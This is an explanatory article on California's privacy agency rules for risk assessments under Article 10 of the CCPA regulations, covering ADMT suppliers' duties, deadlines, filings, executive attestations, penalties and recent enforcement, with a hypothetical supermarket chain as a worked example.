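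A business may, but need not, consult outsiders such as its service providers, experts in detecting bias, some of the people whose data it plans to use, or consumer groups. One commenter wanted independent experts to evaluate ADMT in every case, but the agency declined to require this "at this time". It also dropped a sentence from the 2024 draft that would have required employees to make good-faith efforts to disclose all necessary facts and barred them from misrepresenting any. The cybersecurity audit rules still contain a similar duty.

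Someone with authority to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment. A privacy officer with no say in that decision therefore cannot be the only approver. The draft had required approval from "the individual who decides", but the agency changed this because several people may share a decision. It also removed a requirement to record the date of any review by the board of directors.

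The report must name everyone who supplied information and everyone who reviewed or approved the assessment, except for lawyers who gave legal advice. National Law Review explains that the exception preserves attorney-client privilege. Commenters worried that the named employees could become targets for phishing or political hostility. The agency considered the names necessary for accuracy and accountability.

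### What suppliers must tell their customers

A company that buys screening software may not know how it works, and so cannot explain its logic. Under Section 7153, a business that makes automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) available to another business for significant decisions must provide all the facts available to it that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. This requirement applies only to ADMT trained on personal information.

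The draft duty was wider, covering artificial intelligence as well as ADMT and applying to every trigger. It also required businesses that trained such technology to explain any relevant limitations to its users in plain language. The agency removed the explanation requirement to simplify implementation.

The final duty binds only suppliers that are themselves businesses under the CCPA, so it doesn't cover a start-up below the thresholds. It also depends on how the customer uses the product, because that determines whether the product is ADMT. If a recruiter properly reviews every score, the supplier has no duty to the customer under section 7153, even though the employer might still need an assessment because of another trigger.

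Suppliers were more worried that the section could force them to disclose trade secrets, such as a model's design or training data. The agency told commenters that the CCPA already protects trade secrets in risk assessments. That may reassure suppliers, but it also gives them a reason to withhold the details their customers most want.

### Reusing an assessment

A business can use a single assessment for similar activities that present similar risks. In the agency's example, the toy shop that collects children's birthdays can cover its birthday and November mailings for all its stores in one assessment, because it collects the same information in the same way for the same purpose. The supermarket chain probably couldn't combine its applicant screening with the advertising tracker on its careers page, because their risks are very different.

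A business can also reuse an assessment it prepared for another law if it adds anything California requires that the original lacks. The CPPA based its example on the Colorado Privacy Act's rules, which it said "overlap significantly" with its own. In the example, the company must add some details about the data and the operation, state whether it will go ahead with the operation, and give the name and position of a decisionmaker.

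Several commenters thought this gave businesses little, since a document that meets all of California's requirements would comply anyway. They wanted the agency to accept any assessment "reasonably similar in scope and effect", as they said other state privacy laws do. The agency refused, saying that standard would protect consumers less and leave businesses less sure of what complies.

Colorado requires less administrative detail than California but more reasoning. Its rules, reproduced in ANA's *Data Risk Assessments* (2024), call for a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" that identifies and describes the risks to consumers and demonstrates that the benefits outweigh the risks that remain after safeguards.

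The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) differs from California's rules in when it requires an assessment and what the assessment must contain. Companies must do one when processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, so they have to judge the risk before they know whether they need an assessment. One commenter asked California to adopt this test, but the agency kept its fixed list of triggers. A European assessment must cover the risks and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the company must consult its regulator before starting. California has no equivalent step.

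A company that operates in all three places would therefore do best to write one full assessment, including the risks and benefits, and then add the names and operational details for California. It could not just send its California report to Colorado, because that report may not describe any risks.

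## When is the work due, who answers for it, and what does the agency see?

A business must finish its assessment before it starts any new processing that meets a trigger. For processing it began before 1 January 2026 and continued after that date, it has until 31 December 2027. The CPPA chose that deadline to give businesses about two years from the regulations' approval.

The extra time doesn't cover processing that starts in 2026 or later. Greenberg Traurig's *Revised and New CCPA Regulations Set to Take Effect* (2025) notes that the rules have no grace period before enforcement, unlike some earlier versions of the CCPA and its regulations. The employment lawyers Argento and Tran-Nguyen warn that employers cannot "backfill" an assessment later, because it must include its approval date and its reviewers' names.

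### Updates, reviews and records

After a material change to the processing, the business must update its assessment as soon as it feasibly can, and within 45 calendar days at most. A change is material if it does any of the following:

- creates a new negative impact on consumers' privacy
- makes a negative impact that the business has already identified more severe or more likely
- makes a safeguard less effective

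Material changes may include a new purpose for the processing, a change in the minimum data the business needs, and a change in the risks consumers raise, for instance when many of them complain. So a change can be material even if the business has done nothing differently.

The November 2024 draft required risk assessment updates "immediately". The CPPA settled on 45 days to give businesses time to consult the relevant employees and to match other CCPA deadlines.

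The draft also treated a fall in the benefits as a material change, but the agency removed this to reduce the number of updates. If a company finds that its new software saves no time, the privacy risks may now outweigh the benefits, but the company has no duty to revisit the assessment until its next regular review.

A business must review each risk assessment at least once every three years and correct anything that is no longer accurate. It must keep the original and every updated version for at least five years after finishing each one, and until the processing ends if that takes longer.

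### The supermarket chain's deadlines

The hypothetical supermarket chain began screening job applicants with its software in 2025. It finishes its assessment of the training in August 2026 and starts training the new version in September. On 1 June 2027, it stops removing names and home addresses from the applications it uses for training. This change is material because it weakens a safeguard.

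| Date | What the chain must have done |
|---|---|
| Before training starts in September 2026 | Assessed the training |
| 16 July 2027 | Updated the training assessment, 45 days after the change |
| 31 December 2027 | Assessed the screening that began in 2025 |
| 1 April 2028 | Made its first submission, covering 2026 and 2027 |
| August 2029 | Reviewed the training assessment, unless the 2027 update included a full review |

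If the chain stops training in 2028, it must still keep the original training assessment until August 2031. It must keep the updated version for five years after finishing it, which means until July 2032 if it finishes on time.

If the chain starts screening applicants with the new version in autumn 2027, the deadline for the assessment is unclear. The new version may work differently enough to count as a new activity, which the chain would have to assess first. The chain could also argue that this is the same processing it began in 2025, which would give it until the end of December. The timing rules don't define where one activity ends and another begins, so it is safer to do the assessment before switching.

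### What the business files

After the first submission, due by 1 April 2028, a business must file by 1 April following any year in which it conducted risk assessments. Section 7157 of the CPPA's regulations requires each submission to contain:

- the business's name and a contact person, with a phone number and email address
- the period covered, by month and year
- the number of assessments conducted or updated, in total and for each trigger
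- whether the assessments involved each category of personal and sensitive personal information listed in the CCPA
- the attestation, an executive's statement under penalty of perjury
- the name and job title of the person submitting the information, and the date

Businesses do not routinely file the assessments themselves, although many summaries of the rules say they do. National Law Review, for example, said companies "will need to submit risk assessments" from April 2028. The CPPA's own announcement more accurately refers to "a summary of their risk assessment information", but this could still mislead because the summary contains only the counts and categories above, not the findings of any assessment.

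The agency or the Attorney General can demand the risk assessment reports at any time, and the business then has 30 calendar days to provide them. The draft rules allowed only 10 business days. The agency extended the period to match Colorado's rules after businesses asked for more time.

Even a full report leaves out the benefits and negative impacts. The agency would therefore learn the following about the chain's screening software:

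| Fact about the chain | In the submission? | In the report, if requested? |
|---|---|---|
| It assessed one use of ADMT for significant decisions | Yes | Yes |
| The software rejects job applicants | No | Yes |
| It rejects anyone who scores below 30 | No | Yes |
| The chain compares rejection rates between groups every quarter | No | Yes |
| The chain expects the software to wrongly reject some carers and disabled people | No | No |

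The submission also has a gap that could matter more for enforcement. The duty to file applies to assessments a business has conducted, so a company that ignored Article 10 altogether would have nothing to report. The agency could not tell it apart, from the filings alone, from a company whose data processing doesn't require an assessment. The agency would have to look for other clues, such as advertising trackers on the company's website.

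It is also unclear whether a business must file after a year in which it only updated old assessments, so a cautious business would file. The deadline refers to years in which the business "conducted" assessments, but the count it must report includes those it "conducted or updated".

### Why the agency gave up the abridged assessments

The November 2024 proposal would have given the agency much more information, because businesses would have filed a shortened version of each assessment, called an abridged risk assessment. According to a CPPA fact sheet about an earlier draft, from March 2024, businesses would have filed any new or updated abridged assessments every year after the first submission.

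The agency dropped the abridged assessments to reduce the work of preparing a submission, as some commenters had asked. It said the remaining information was enough to check whether businesses are carrying out the rules and to publish the summary of filed assessments that the CCPA requires. The counts would also show where businesses might need more guidance.

The agency's reasons for collecting less information are hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires businesses to regularly submit their risk assessments. The submission gives the number of assessments and, as the statute also requires, states whether the processing involves sensitive information, but it omits the weighing of benefits against risks. The required public summary can therefore report, for instance, how many assessments involved selling or sharing data, but not what risks businesses found or what they did about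 them, unless the agency requests a large number of reports.

The best defence of the change is that a small regulator could not read every assessment and can still demand the reports it wants. The rules may cover tens of thousands of companies, many of which would have several assessments. But abridged assessments would have helped the agency choose which reports to demand. With only counts and categories, it will mostly have to rely on complaints, news stories and its own investigations.

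### What the executive swears to

A member of the business's executive management team must make the submission. That person must be directly responsible for the business's compliance with the risk assessment rules, know enough about its assessments to give accurate information, and have authority to file.

This executive makes three statements in the attestation:

- The business conducted a risk assessment for its triggering activities during the period covered.
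- The executive meets the conditions for making the submission.
- The information submitted is true and correct.

Only the last statement is expressly made under penalty of perjury, but that penalty probably covers the other two, because the attestation is part of the information submitted.

The executive does not swear that the benefits outweighed the risks, that the safeguards work, or that the assessments were good. They could truthfully attest to an assessment that found the processing would do more harm than good. They also don't need to have approved the assessments. At the supermarket chain, the head of personnel approved the screening, but a different executive could make the attestation.

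The 2024 proposal would have required an executive to attest in a signed certification that they had "reviewed, understood, and approved" the business's risk assessments, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements*. The agency removed that statement and the signature requirement, and gave companies more freedom to choose which executive files. A post on LexBlog describes the final certification as signed, but the executive now only has to provide a name, a job title and the date. The agency said the new version still ensures "accountability at the highest levels of the business".

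That is true of whether the work took place, but much less so of its quality. Under the proposal, an executive who had never read the assessments would have been making a false statement. The final rules only require the executive to know enough to fill in the form accurately.

The attestation may still make executives careful about completeness. The agency's announcement describes it as a statement that "required risk assessments were completed", which suggests that it covers every activity that needed one by then. If the supermarket chain forgot to assess the advertising tracker on its careers page, the attestation would be wrong. Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. But an executive who signs without asking whether the list is complete is taking a risk.

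### Penalties and enforcement so far

A violation of Article 10 is also a violation of the CCPA. The agency can impose a fine of up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional or involves someone the business knows is under 16. The Attorney General can seek penalties of the same size in court.

These amounts are small unless there are many violations, so the size of a penalty depends largely on how regulators count violations. If the supermarket chain never assessed its screening software, they might count one violation, or one for each of the 40,000 people who apply in a year. The maximum for unintentional violations would be $2,663 in the first case and about $107 million in the second. The provision that makes a breach of the regulations a breach of the CCPA doesn't settle which count is right.

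Recent penalties have been far above the minimum but far below that theoretical maximum. The agency approved a $1.35 million penalty in autumn 2025, before Article 10 took effect (Privacy World, *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty*, 2025). In February 2026 it fined a sports media and technology company $1.10 million in a case that Alston & Bird links to regulators' scrutiny of online tracking. The Attorney General secured $2.75 million from Disney over failures to honour opt-outs (Duball, *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*).

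A settlement with General Motors soon broke that record. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) announced the settlement on 8 May 2026. It includes $12.75 million in civil penalties and is subject to court approval. The Attorney General alleged that between 2020 and 2024 the company sold two data brokers the location and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians without telling those Californians. The company reportedly made about $20 million from such sales nationwide.

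The case concerned a lack of notice, misleading statements, and keeping and reusing data beyond the company's original purpose for collecting it. It did not enforce Article 10, which took effect after the sales, but the remedy requires General Motors to assess, mitigate and document the risks of collecting data through OnStar, its in-car assistance service. The company must also report its privacy assessments to the Attorney General's department, the district attorneys involved and the agency. Under Article 10 alone, it would have to hand over reports only if a regulator asked.

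The agency has also begun auditing companies it has not accused of anything. It formally launched an Audits Division in February 2026, according to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026). The division's first audit, announced on 21 July, covers gig economy platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Skadden compares it to the market studies of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator.

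CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms* (2026) describes an audit of whether workers and customers can get access to their own data, including whether companies answer fully and within 45 days. The audit does not focus on risk assessments either, but the platforms are obvious candidates for Article 10. CalPrivacy notes that they may collect precise location and biometric data, and that their algorithms affect workers' pay and can lead to suspension.

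Regulators have had little of Article 10 to enforce so far. Until the end of 2027, a missing assessment is a violation only if the processing started in 2026 or later. The agency can already demand reports for that newer processing, but companies have not yet begun filing submissions for it to check.

### Guidance from the agency

CalPrivacy's short guide for businesses, *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, puts risk assessments first. In February 2026, the agency's general counsel scheduled more detailed help for that spring, a quick guide and compliance checklist on risk assessments (Laird, 2026, *Regulations Update*).

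Businesses will file through the agency's website. The CPPA's *November 5* (2026) page lists papers for the board's meeting on 5 and 6 November, but none of their titles mentions risk assessments or a form for filing them. At that meeting, the board voted unanimously to begin changing other parts of the regulations. According to Consumer Protection Dispatch's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, the proposed amendments concern how businesses report on consumers' requests and how they honour opt-out signals, which browsers and other tools send on a person's behalf.
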